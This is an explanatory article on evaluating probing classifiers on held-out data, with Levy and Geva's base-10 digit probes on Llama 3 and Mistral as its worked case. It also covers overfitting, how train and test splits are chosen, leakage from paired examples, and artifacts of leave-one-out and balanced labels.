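# Held-out evaluation of probes and what a perfect score on a small test set shows

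## What a probe is and why it is tested on examples it has not seen

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a neural network's internal activations, while the network itself stays fixed. The property can be almost anything that can be labeled, such as the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a review, or the tens digit of a number. It is hard to tell what a large network's activations represent by looking at them, and a probe that predicts the label well is some evidence that they contain information about it. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2022), Belinkov traces the method to perhaps two papers from 2015, in which researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

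A probe can get every training example right and still have found nothing, so researchers keep some examples out of training and test the probe on those. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to read the digits of numbers up to 2,000 from two language models. In one of the models, at its best layer, the probes got every digit right on 200 numbers not used in training.

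### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, parts of words or single characters. The two models Levy and Geva worked with, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, split numbers differently. Llama's vocabulary has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so 375 is one token, while Mistral's has one token per digit, so 375 becomes three.

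The model then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write what happens at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the vector from the layer below. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and h′_ℓ is the incoming vector plus the attention output. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. The vector for one token at one layer is called the activation, or hidden state.

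In both models, that vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024; Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mistral 7B*, 2023). Mistral therefore produces four activations at each layer for the four digits of 1,234, or 128 vectors in total. Levy and Geva kept only the last token's activations. Both models work from left to right, so an activation can carry information about its own token and earlier ones but not later ones, and the whole number could be present only at the last digit.

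### Fitting a probe

Suppose the aim is to read the tens digit at layer 10. The researcher runs the model on each training number and saves the layer-10 activation, which for 1,800 numbers gives 1,800 vectors of 4,096 entries. Next to each vector goes its label, the true tens digit. Then comes the fitting. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = Wh + b

where h is the activation, W a table of weights, b an offset and ŷ the prediction. If the prediction is a single number, W is one row of 4,096 weights. Least squares, the usual method for numerical targets, picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors on the training examples as small as possible. Levy and Geva fitted their probes this way, without an offset, though with a twist in the target: theirs are circular probes, which map the activation to a point in a plane and read the digit from the point's angle. The last step is to apply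 the finished probe to activations and count how often it is right.

In Belinkov's notation, the original model f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is its activation at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. D_O is the dataset on which f learned its own task, and D_P is the set of labelled examples for the probe. The score, PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), depends on all four, though people often quote it as a fact about f alone. A different choice of D_P can change the score even with the same model and the same kind of probe. Belinkov noted at the time that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition had received little study.

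### Why a perfect training score carries no information

Take activations with three entries instead of 4,096, and two training examples:

- a = (1, 0, 1), with label 3
- b = (0, 1, 1), with label 7

A linear probe without an offset multiplies each entry of its input by a weight and adds the results. The weights (3, 7, 0) give 3 for a and 7 for b, which is a perfect score. The weights (0, 4, 3) give the same outputs, as do (3−t, 7−t, t) for any value of t.

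If we replace the labels with random ones, say 8 for a and 1 for b, the weights (8−t, 1−t, t) fit those perfectly too. The training score is the same as before, although there is no longer any relationship between the examples and their labels to find.

Probes that fit the original labels perfectly can disagree on a vector that was not used in fitting. For c = (1, 1, 0), the weights (3, 7, 0) predict 10 and the weights (0, 4, 3) predict 4. Across all the perfect probes, the prediction is 10 − 2t, which can be any number. Least-squares software commonly breaks the tie by choosing the shortest weight vector, which here gives t = 10/3 and a prediction of about 3.3. That prediction depends partly on a and b and partly on the software's convention. It is right for c if the labels follow the geometry of the activations in the way the convention favours, and the only way to find out is to check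 c's label.

The general case works the same way. Stack n training activations, each with d entries, as the rows of a matrix H, and put the labels in a column y. A perfect fit is a solution w of Hw = y. If the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible y. One of them is

w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

and multiplying by H gives back y, whatever y was. Independence is possible only when n is no larger than d. In the digit experiment n is 1,800 and d is 4,096, so there is plenty of room: at least 2,296 directions remain in which the weights can change without altering a single training prediction. A circular probe outputs two coordinates instead of one number, but each coordinate has its own row of weights and its own system of equations, so the argument goes through twice.

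A linear probe is guaranteed to fit any set of labels only if the training vectors are linearly independent. If we add a third training example to the toy case, e = (1, 1, 2), which is a + b, then every linear probe that gives 3 and 7 for a and b must give 10 for e. If e has any other label, no linear probe can fit all three examples. A similar problem occurs in Mistral before the first layer, where the last token's vector depends only on the last digit. Two thousand numbers then share ten vectors, so no probe can read the tens digit from them. Once the layers have mixed in the earlier digits, the vectors differ, and 1,800 different vectors in 4,096 dimensions will usually be independent, but not always. We can check any particular layer by computing the rank of H.

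Overfitting means that the fit captures accidents of the training examples that do not recur in other examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that large image classifiers learned entirely random labels perfectly, but their error on new images approached 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Linear probes are much simpler, but *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) finds that they can also overfit when some of the training labels are wrong and the probe can use every direction in the activation space.

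A probe with more weights than examples can still be useful. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the same networks, when trained on the real labels, also had low error on new images. A model can get a perfect training score whether or not it generalizes, and the held-out score shows whether it does. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a control that shuffles the training labels but not the test labels, to check whether the held-out score depended on the true pairing of activations and labels.

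### Training, validation and test sets

Most machine-learning experiments divide their examples into three sets. The training set is used to fit the weights. The validation set is used to make choices that fitting does not, such as which layer to read, whether to use a linear or a more flexible probe, and how strongly to penalise large weights. The test set is used only for the final score. "Held-out" covers both the validation and the test examples, since neither are used to fit the weights.

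The middle set is used to choose among probes, because there are usually many. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted 480 linear probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. The researchers ranked the probes by their score on one dataset, kept the best probe for each training dataset, and tested those six further. If they had reported only the winners' ranking scores, part of each score would have been luck, because ranking selects lucky probes along with good ones.

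A strict version of the final step is to seal the test set and open it only once, which makes it hard to keep adjusting the probe until a failure disappears. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for traces of the path that a language model did not take in a symbolic environment. He fixed the criterion for success in advance and scored the probe once. The probe failed, scoring 0.020 on 293 pairs of cases, against 0.195 for a baseline that had only the text and the model's observed choice.

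In practice, researchers don't always keep a separate test set, and they use the terms "validation" and "test" loosely. Levy and Geva divided their 2,000 numbers into 1,800 for training and 200 for validation. They had no separate test set, so the accuracies they report are for the 200 validation numbers.

### From a held-out score to a claim about the model

Researchers usually use probes to learn something about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), John Hewitt's essay on his work with Percy Liang, explains why this is difficult. Researchers start with the hypothesis that a model has developed some notion of a property without being taught it, and encodes that notion because it helps with the model's task. This is difficult to test directly, so probing tests a different hypothesis, that the activations have features that predict the property. A specific family of functions,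 such as linear ones, must be able to extract these features after training in a specific manner on a specific dataset. The features must also "generalize to examples held-out during this training process" and do better than a baseline.

Held-out accuracy speaks to one clause of that sentence, and the other clauses mostly say how narrow the finding is. Even so, people use a held-out score to support a whole chain of claims, each going further than the one before. For the digit probes the chain runs:

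1. The probes read the digits correctly on these 200 numbers.
2. They would do so on other numbers picked in the same way.
3. They would do so on numbers of other kinds, such as larger ones, or numbers in the middle of a sentence.
4. The model represents numbers by their digits.
5. The model uses those digits when it calculates.

The score is all the evidence needed for claim 1, without any statistics. Extending the result to other numbers picked in the same way requires inference from a sample, and the size of the held-out set determines how strong a conclusion the score supports. If every number in the experiment appeared on its own, sampling theory cannot show whether the result also holds for numbers in the middle of a sentence.

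Researchers disagree about whether a held-out score can show that a model "represents" something. Barez and colleagues count "P is encoded" among the conclusions that a probe can properly support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are stricter. For example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a harmful request, they would let one say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents it there. The disagreement is partly about words, but Hewitt illustrates a real worry behind it. Someone can train a network to classify the pictures that a camera takes, but nobody would say that the camera had learned to classify images, because the network does the classifying, using information in the pictures. "Decodable" seems the better word for what a probe establishes, because it describes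 what the researcher did and leaves open how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the probe.

Claiming that the model uses the information is a larger step still, because the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the model's output. In Belinkov's notation, the probe g takes in f_l(x) and predicts the label z, so its accuracy would be the same even if every later layer ignored the digits. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to interfere with the activations, for instance by patching, which means swapping in an activation from a different input and observing the effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies both methods to image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, yet patching those tokens no longer affected the model's answer. In the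 middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but patching the object tokens flipped the answer.

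## A probe that read every digit correctly on 200 numbers

Levy and Geva give an example of the peculiar mistakes language models make in arithmetic. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. All four answers have one wrong digit, but 831 and 834 are within 2 of the correct sum, while 633 is off by 200. A model that stored each number as one quantity, with a little noise, should mostly make small errors.

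Levy and Geva gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected one digit of the answer, often not the last. They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It got 6% of the pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens did and 8% when the hundreds did, even though the numbers in that last group were at least 100 apart. Llama writes any number up to 999 as a single token, so these errors can't come from writing the answer one digit at a time. Levy and Geva suspected that the model's activations represent a number digit by digit, and they trained probes to find out.

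### From an activation to a digit

The researchers fed each number from 1 to 2,000 to the model on its own and fitted probes at every layer. They wanted to compare base 10 with other bases, such as base 2, which writes every number with the digits 0 and 1. For each base, they drew a new random split of the 2,000 numbers.

The circular probe starts by turning each digit into a point on a circle. In base b, the digit t becomes

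circle_b(t) = (cos 2πt/b, sin 2πt/b)

In base 10 this spaces the digits 36 degrees apart on a circle, so 9 and 0 are neighbours, whereas on a line they would be at opposite ends.

Fitting comes next. For one place in the number (say, the tens), one base and one layer, least squares finds the table of weights P that makes this sum as small as possible over the training numbers:

Σ ‖P h − circle_b(x_i)‖²

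Here h is again the activation, x_i is the digit in the chosen place, and P has one row of weights for each coordinate.

To read a digit from a new activation, the probe computes P h and finds the angle of the resulting point with atan2. This form of the arctangent uses both coordinates, so it gives opposite points different angles. Because atan2 returns angles between −180 and 180 degrees, 360 is added to negative ones. The angle is then multiplied by b/360 and rounded to the nearest whole number to give the digit, with b counting as 0. The point's distance from the centre is not used. Levy and Geva use one probe for each place and join the digits together.

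Levy and Geva took the method from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which used it on days of the week and months of the year. That study first reduced each activation to its five principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, "to avoid overfitting", so each probe had 10 weights. Levy and Geva's formula has no such step, so each of their probes has 8,192 weights.

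### Reading 1,472

Suppose the number is 1,472 and the four base-10 probes give the outputs below. The outputs are invented, but the rest follows from the formulas.

| Place | True digit | Target point | Probe's output | Angle | Before rounding | Digit read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 1 | (0.81, 0.59) | (0.90, 0.50) | 29.1° | 0.81 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.70, 0.60) | 139.4° | 3.87 | 4 |
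| Tens | 7 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.20, −0.80) | 256.0° | 7.11 | 7 |
| Units | 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | (0.45, 0.70) | 57.3° | 1.59 | 2 |

None of the outputs matches its target exactly, yet the probes read 1,472 correctly. The units digit came closest to being misread, with an output almost 15 degrees from its target. If that probe had given (0.55, 0.70), the angle would have been 51.8 degrees and the digit would have been read as 1. The result, 1,471, would count as an error because Levy and Geva score a number as correct only if every digit is right.

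### Base 10 against the other bases

The next table gives Levy and Geva's accuracies, along with the number of digits needed to write numbers up to 2,000 and the tolerance, which is how far the angle can be off before the probe reads the wrong digit. In base b, neighbouring digits are 360/b degrees apart, so the tolerance is half that, 180/b. The accuracies are averaged over layers 3 and up because the model has not yet combined the tokens of longer numbers in the first layers.

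| Base | Digits needed | Tolerance | Llama, average | Mistral, average | Llama, best layer | Mistral, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 90° | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 7 | 60° | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 45° | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 36° | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 5 | 30° | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 4 | 25.7° | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
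| 8 | 4 | 22.5° | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 4 | 20° | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 4 | 18° | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 4 | 16.4° | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 4 | 15° | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 3 | 13.8° | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 3 | 12.9° | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.18° | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 2000 | 1 (2 for 2,000 itself) | 0.09° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

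The perfect score is Mistral's 1.00 in base 10. One error in 200 numbers would give 0.995, which some software also rounds to 1.00, but Levy and Geva write that the probes reach "perfect accuracy on the validation set". Llama scored 0.96, so about 8 of its 200 numbers had at least one wrong digit.

Levy and Geva use the other bases as a baseline. Most have an average accuracy of 0.2 or less, and only base 5 comes close to base 10. In base 2000, where one probe has to read the whole number, average accuracy is under 1%. They conclude that the activations do not hold the number's value in circular form precisely enough for arithmetic.

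That conclusion is narrow, because a probe could score near zero in base 2000 even if the activations hold the approximate value quite well. In base 2000, an angle that is off by one degree gives an answer that is off by five or six, which is scored as wrong. The probe also has less to learn from, since every number has its own label and the right answer for a validation number never occurs in training. In base 10, each units digit occurs about 180 times. Levy and Geva cite earlier linear probes whose predictions correlated strongly with the true numbers but were seldom exact. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compares whole sets of number representations by the distances between them. The logarithm of the number's size explains 55–63% of the variation in those distances, and the count of digits explains 8–15%. The study also finds that digit structure is real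 but subordinate to size.

Base 9 is a much fairer comparison. It allows an error of 20 degrees, slightly more than base 10, needs the same four digits, and has slightly more training examples per units digit. Yet its averages are 0.07 and 0.08. Bases 13 and 14 need only three digits and do no better. Tolerance and the number of digits can't explain why base 10 does so well, so the reason must be in the activations.

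### Why base 5 comes second

The last digit of a number in base b is its remainder after division by b. For base 5, the remainder depends only on the last decimal digit, so 1,472, which ends in 2, has remainder 2. For base 9, it depends on every decimal digit, because a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 1,472 add up to 14, so its remainder is 5. If a model holds the decimal digits separately, the last digit in base 5 follows directly from one of them, but the last digit in base 9 has to be calculated from all of them.

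Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested remainders directly. They trained a language model with 300 million parameters and probed its number embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Remainders after division by 2, 10, 5 and 4 scored 96.1, 85.4, 63.5 and 34.9, while remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 scored near 0. This fits the failure of base 9 and the relative success of base 5, though a remainder gives only the last digit. The second-to-last digit in base 5 depends on the decimal tens digit and on whether the units digit is 5 or more, so Mistral's 0.98 in base 5 shows that a probe can also read some combinations of digits from its activations. The remainder after division by 2 is the easiest to read, but base 2 has a low score, presumably because a number counts as correct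 only if all eleven binary digits are right.

Levy and Geva presume that the models favour base 10 because numbers appear in decimal in the training data. Fu and colleagues have since found some support for this. When they trained models only on six-digit addition in base 15, the readable remainders became those from division by 3, 5 and 15.

### Whether the digits really lie on a circle

A circular probe can succeed on activations that contain no circle. If a model had a separate direction for each of the ten digits, a linear map could send those directions to any ten points in the plane, including points on a circle, and the probe would score just as well.

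Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, compared a circular probe with probes that assume no circle. They gave Gemma 2 2B additions of two three-digit numbers and used the activation at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the model's answer. They held out 30% of the 800 sums for evaluation. In the last layers, the circular probe, a small neural network and logistic regression, which has a separate row of weights for each digit, all reached about 92%. A linear probe that had to place the digits along a line failed. Sun and colleagues take this as support for a circular encoding, but because logistic regression did as well as the circular probe, the scores fit ten separate directions equally well. When the sums were steps in a longer chain of reasoning, the circular probe fell behind, at about 85% against 92%.

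Levy and Geva also have evidence for the circle from plots that don't use a digit-reading probe. They projected Llama's layer-2 activations for the numbers from 0 to 999 onto the two directions of greatest variation, and the numbers formed two half circles, one of which contained 0 to 99. At layer 5, they averaged the activations of all numbers with the same tens digit, and the ten averages also showed a circular pattern.

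Averages can mislead, however, because they hide how widely the individual numbers scatter. Fu and colleagues found an example in an LSTM, an older type of network. Its number embeddings had a stronger pattern repeating every ten numbers than those of a comparable transformer, the type of network that Llama and Mistral are. Yet probes did no better than guessing at reading the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings, because the scatter among numbers with the same last digit was too large compared with the differences between digits. The probes' accuracy on held-out numbers rules out this problem for Llama and Mistral.

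### Number words and edited digits

Levy and Geva also tested the Llama probes, which had been trained only on numerals, on the number words from "zero" to "fifty". The best layer, layer 14, got 35 of the 51 words right (68.6%). This is good evidence that words and numerals share some of their representation, but the test is small and includes no numbers with hundreds or thousands.

The other follow-up tested whether Llama uses what the probes read. Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3 they reversed the part of the activation that lies along the tens probe's two directions. This moves the point halfway round the circle, which adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry, so 375 should become 325. They did this for every number from 0 to 999 and for each of the three digit places.

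The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. A comparable edit with a linear probe succeeded in less than 1% of cases, and swapping in a random number would succeed in 0.1%. Still, at least 85% of the edits did not produce exactly the intended number. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some of the information may have moved on before layer 3. They had also multiplied the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. The experiment shows that a strong push along these directions can change the answer in the predicted way, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them at their normal strength.

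They also counted answers that were "close", such as those where the edited digit was off by one. These made up 47% of answers for the hundreds digit and 50% for both the tens and the units. The units result is by far the hardest to get by luck, because a random number below 1,000 falls within 100 of the target about one time in five, within 10 about one time in fifty, and within 1 about three times in a thousand.

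Both follow-ups used Llama. The Mistral probes, which had the perfect score, went through neither.

### What "always" would require

Of Mistral's best layer, Levy and Geva write that "the number can always be recreated perfectly." For the numbers from 1 to 2,000, typed on their own, this could be literally true. Each of them was either among the 200 or in the training set, and the probes have enough weights to fit the training numbers exactly. But in that case nine tenths of the successes would be fit, with no prediction involved. For "always" to hold more widely, several other things would have to be true:

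- The probes would have to do as well with a different random split. Levy and Geva report one split per base, and 200 correct answers out of 200 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.
- The score would have to hold up on fresh numbers after the choice of layer, since Levy and Geva picked the best layer on the same 200 numbers. The average over layers 3 and up is 0.92.
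- The digits would have to stay readable when the number is part of a sentence or a sum, where the activation also carries information about the surrounding text.
- The method would have to work for larger numbers. Up to 2,000, the thousands digit is always 0 or 1, except in 2,000 itself. The thousands probe has never had a 3 to learn from, so nothing in the experiment shows that it could read 3,000.

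## How the held-out examples are chosen

Levy and Geva drew their 200 validation numbers at random, which scattered them among the 1,800 training numbers. If they had held out all the numbers from 1,400 to 1,599 instead, the same kind of probe might have scored much worse. A held-out score is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the held-out examples.

Choosing the held-out examples has to start with the split unit, which must fall wholly on one side of the split. It can be a prompt, a number, a template or a whole dataset. In Levy and Geva's experiment each number appeared once, so every row was its own unit. Often one unit produces many rows. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined several well-known probing studies, including one whose probes read the state of each square on the board from a network that predicts Othello moves. Garg took eight positions from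 each of 1,000 games and all 64 squares of each position, for 512,000 rows. Positions from the same game share their early moves, and Garg split the data by game, with 200 games for the test. Under a split by row, the probes would have trained on positions that also appear in the test set.

Leakage is information about the held-out examples that reaches the probe through its training examples. Whether a resemblance between the two sets counts as leakage depends on the claim being tested. If both sets contain positions from the same 1,000 games, the overlap is a problem for a claim about new games but not for a claim about further positions from those games.

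The choice of unit to hold out can change the score noticeably. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared probes tested on the grammatical phenomenon they were trained on with probes tested on a different one. It reports higher accuracy within a phenomenon, by 14% on average at one of the two places in the sentence where the researchers read the activations and by 6.6% at the other.

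### Four ways to split the numbers from 1 to 2,000

The table shows four splits and what each would leave in the training set when 1,472 is held out.

| Split unit | Held-out examples | Left in training | What a low score could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A random tenth of the prompts, with each number in five prompts | 1,472 itself, in other prompts | The probe depends on the wording |
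| Number | 200 random numbers | Usually both 1,471 and 1,473 | The probe memorised whole numbers |
| Block | 1,400 to 1,599 | Nothing between 1,399 and 1,600 | The probe depends on nearby numbers |
| Digit value | The 200 numbers with 7 in the tens place | No number with 7 in the tens place | The probe learned each digit separately |

With five prompts per number, there are 10,000 prompts. If a researcher holds out a random 1,000, the chance that a held-out prompt's number is missing from training is about one in 10,000. Nearly every held-out prompt uses a number the probe was trained on, so a probe that had memorised which activations go with which number could pass. The split does test whether the probe still works on new wording.

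Under a random split by number, a held-out number such as 1,472 usually has similar numbers in the training set. The chance that both its neighbours, 1,471 and 1,473, are in training is (1,800/1,999) × (1,799/1,998), or about 81%, and the chance that at least one is there is 99%. The number 472, which has the same last three digits, is in training 90% of the time. Each units, tens or hundreds digit still occurs about 180 times in training, so the split tests only new combinations of familiar digits.

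Training on neighbouring numbers helps a probe more with some digits than with others. A probe that could only tell a number's rough size might get the thousands and hundreds digits of 1,472 from its neighbours in the training set, but not the units digit, which is different in 1,471 and 1,473. Levy and Geva's base-9 probes were trained on just as many neighbours and still failed on most numbers, so neighbours alone can't explain the perfect score in base 10.

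Holding out 1,400 to 1,599 removes neighbouring numbers from training. Every tens and units digit still occurs exactly 180 times in training, but no training number has 14 or 15 as its thousands and hundreds digits. A hundreds probe that could recognise a 4 only by relying on training numbers of similar size would fail on this test. The training and test numbers still share token sequences in Mistral, where the three tokens of 472, a training number, are also the last three tokens of 1,472.

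The block's position also matters, because a block in the middle of the range has training numbers on both sides, while one at the top has them only below. *H-Probes* (2026) describes a test at the top of a range. The researchers trained probes to read distances in a tree from a language model's activations, using trees of depth 1–2. The probes still worked to a substantial degree on trees of depth 3–4. A similar test that trained on numbers up to 999 and tested on larger ones would fail for a trivial reason, since the thousands digit would be 0 in every training example.

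Holding out a digit value removes one answer from the training set completely. This could help show whether the digits lie on a circle or have ten separate directions, a question that the accuracies reported by Sun and colleagues left open. If the tens digits lie on a circle in the activations, any two that are not opposite each other determine a linear map of the circle's plane. The nine remaining digits are therefore more than enough to fit the probe, and a held-out 7 lands between 6 and 8. If the model instead has ten directions at right angles to one another, fitting the probe on nine of them doesn't constrain its output for the tenth. The smallest weights that fit the nine would send the tenth to the centre of the circle, where the angle is meaningless.

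Holding out every example of a class only works for a probe that can give an answer it never saw in training. A logistic regression probe that classifies digits has a separate row of weights for each digit, so it cannot learn to answer 7 without any 7s in its training set. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a token-identity probe that scored 23.4% on tokens that occurred in its training set and 0.0% on those that did not, which were about a third of the evaluation tokens. Because the probe cannot output a token it was not trained on, it would score 0.0% on those tokens whatever the activations contain.

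Levy and Geva's random split may contain one such case. The number 2,000 had a one in ten chance of being among the 200 held-out numbers, and if it was, the thousands probe had to predict a 2 when none of its training labels was a 2.

### Near-copies with opposite labels

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) describes a leak in the study's own earlier analysis. The probes were meant to detect when a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Yen trained them on 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a dataset that replaces the right answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type. Each example had one version with the contradiction and one without.

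A random split by row often put one version of an example in training and the other in the test set. With that split, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Yen split by example, which kept the two versions together, accuracy at that layer was 0.56. The best layer reached about 0.88.

We can see how leakage lowers a score with a simplified model of the activations. Let each activation be

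x = q + yεu

Here q is the part that belongs to the particular question. It has length 1 and is at right angles to the corresponding part of every other question. The label y is +1 with a contradiction and −1 without, u is a direction of length 1 that all the questions share, at right angles to every q, and ε is how strongly the label shows up along it. Suppose the training set contains one version of each of n questions, and the probe uses the shortest weights that fit all the training labels exactly. Its output is then

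- y · nε² / (nε² + 1) for a new question
- y · (nε² − 1) / (nε² + 1) for the other version of a training question

The probe is right when its output has the same sign as y. It is always right on new questions, but it is right on the other version of a training question only if nε² is greater than 1.

With 400 training questions and ε = 0.04, nε² is 0.64, and the probe outputs about 0.39y for new questions and −0.22y for the other versions of the training questions. It therefore scores 100% on the new questions and 0% on the other versions. To fit the training labels, the probe used each question's own part q as well as the shared direction u. The other version of a question has the same q but the opposite label, so q pushes the output toward the wrong answer. At ε = 0.1, the label signal along u is strong enough to outweigh q, and the probe scores 100% on both tests.

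Real activations are noisier. A random split also leaves many pairs whole in the training set, which makes it easier for the probe to find what distinguishes the two versions. That may be why Yen's probe scored 0.244 and not zero. The score of 0.56 on the proper split suggests that layer 8 held little information distinguishing the two versions, so the probe had little to counteract what it had memorised about the questions.

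If copies of an example appear in both the training and held-out sets with the same label, this leakage raises the score. Suppose we label each number from 1 to 2,000 by coin toss and put each number in five prompts. If activations for the same number are similar across prompts, a probe can memorise the 2,000 labels and get nearly every held-out prompt right under a random split by prompt. If we split by number, so that all five prompts for a number are in the same set, the probe's expected accuracy drops to 50%.

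This second kind of leakage is harder to notice because a score near 100% looks like success, whereas a score of 0.244 on a two-way choice makes people look for a mistake.

### Cross-validation and the trouble with balanced labels

A single 1,800/200 split scores the probe on only a tenth of the numbers. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k equal parts, or folds, and fits k probes, leaving out a different fold each time. Each probe then makes predictions for the fold it did not train on. With ten folds, the digit experiment would give 2,000 held-out predictions from ten probes instead of 200 from one. We could not treat the ten scores as independent, though, because any two probes would share 1,600 of their 1,800 training numbers.

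Each split unit must also stay within a single fold. Later in the study, Yen fitted probes to claims that the model had extracted from biographies, using five folds and keeping all the claims about any one person in the same fold.

Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every example its own fold. For 2,000 numbers this means 2,000 fits, but some linear probes have a shortcut. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty, of strength λ, on large weights. With the activations as the rows of a matrix A, one fit to all the data gives every leave-one-out error:

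leave-one-out error = eᵢ / (1 − sᵢ)

where eᵢ is the ordinary training error on example i and sᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used leave-one-out within their training set to choose λ, and kept a separate test set for the score.

Leave-one-out accuracy can be far below chance when the labels are random. Suppose 100 examples are randomly labelled, 50 as A and 50 as B, and the predictor ignores the activations and always gives the more common label in its training set. If we hold out an A, the training set has 49 As and 50 Bs, so the predictor predicts B. If we hold out a B, it predicts A. Its accuracy is therefore 0%.

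This happens because the labels are exactly balanced. With the totals fixed at 50 and 50, holding out an A always leaves a majority of Bs in the training set. If each label came from its own coin toss, the other 99 would carry no information about the held-out one, and the expected accuracy would be 50%. A larger held-out set weakens the effect. If we hold out 200 of 2,000 balanced labels at random, the same predictor averages about 47%.

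The target points for the ten digits lie on a circle and average to its centre. If we hold out the digit 7, the other nine points average to a point on the opposite side of the centre from 7. A probe that learned nothing useful and always predicted this average would read every held-out 7 as a 2.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 13B's activations for statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations. As a comparison, Marks shuffled the model's weights and trained the probes again. The probe for truth then scored below the 50% or so expected by chance, and a reader asked in a 2024 forum discussion how that could happen.

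Marks suggested that the probe had picked up accidental links between truth and particular words. In a later reply, listed in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Marks wrote that the two datasets, "cities" and "neg_cities", had 1,500 statements each and that the activations had 5,120 entries. Marks had trained on a random 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The same reply adds that with small datasets such a split "can actually introduce dependencies between the train and test data".

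Another participant illustrated this with ten statements about India, five true and five false. An 80/20 split might put eight in the training set and two in the test set. If both held-out statements are false, the training set has five true statements about India and three false ones. A probe that learns to favour "true" for statements about India will get both held-out statements wrong. If one held-out statement is true and the other false, the training set is balanced and the probe has no majority to learn. A predictor that chooses the majority label among the eight training statements, and guesses when there is a tie, has an expected accuracy of 28% on the held-out statements. Across 3,000 statements the overall imbalance is small, but a probe with 5,120 weights can learn a separate tendency towards "true" or "false" for each of many countries and cities.

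The two datasets also contain pairs like Yen's. Each statement in "neg_cities" is one from "cities" with "not" inserted, which reverses its truth value. Marks split the datasets at random, so a statement could be in the training set while its negation was in the test set. Garg measured the effect of these pairs with classifiers that used only the text. A set of small decision trees, trained on "cities" and tested on "neg_cities", scored 0.35 because the city-country pairs it had memorised had the opposite labels in the test set. A linear classifier, which had learned almost nothing from the training data, scored 0.47.

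One remedy proposed in the discussion was to draw both the training and the test statements from the full dataset with replacement, so that a statement stays available after it has been drawn. This removes the forced balance, but the same statement can then appear in both sets. Marks instead ran a new experiment on 10,000 generated texts to check that scores far below 50% do not occur with more data. For the city statements, one could also keep each statement in the same set as its negation, or keep all the statements about a country in one set, so that the probe can't learn to lean toward true or false for any country in the test set.

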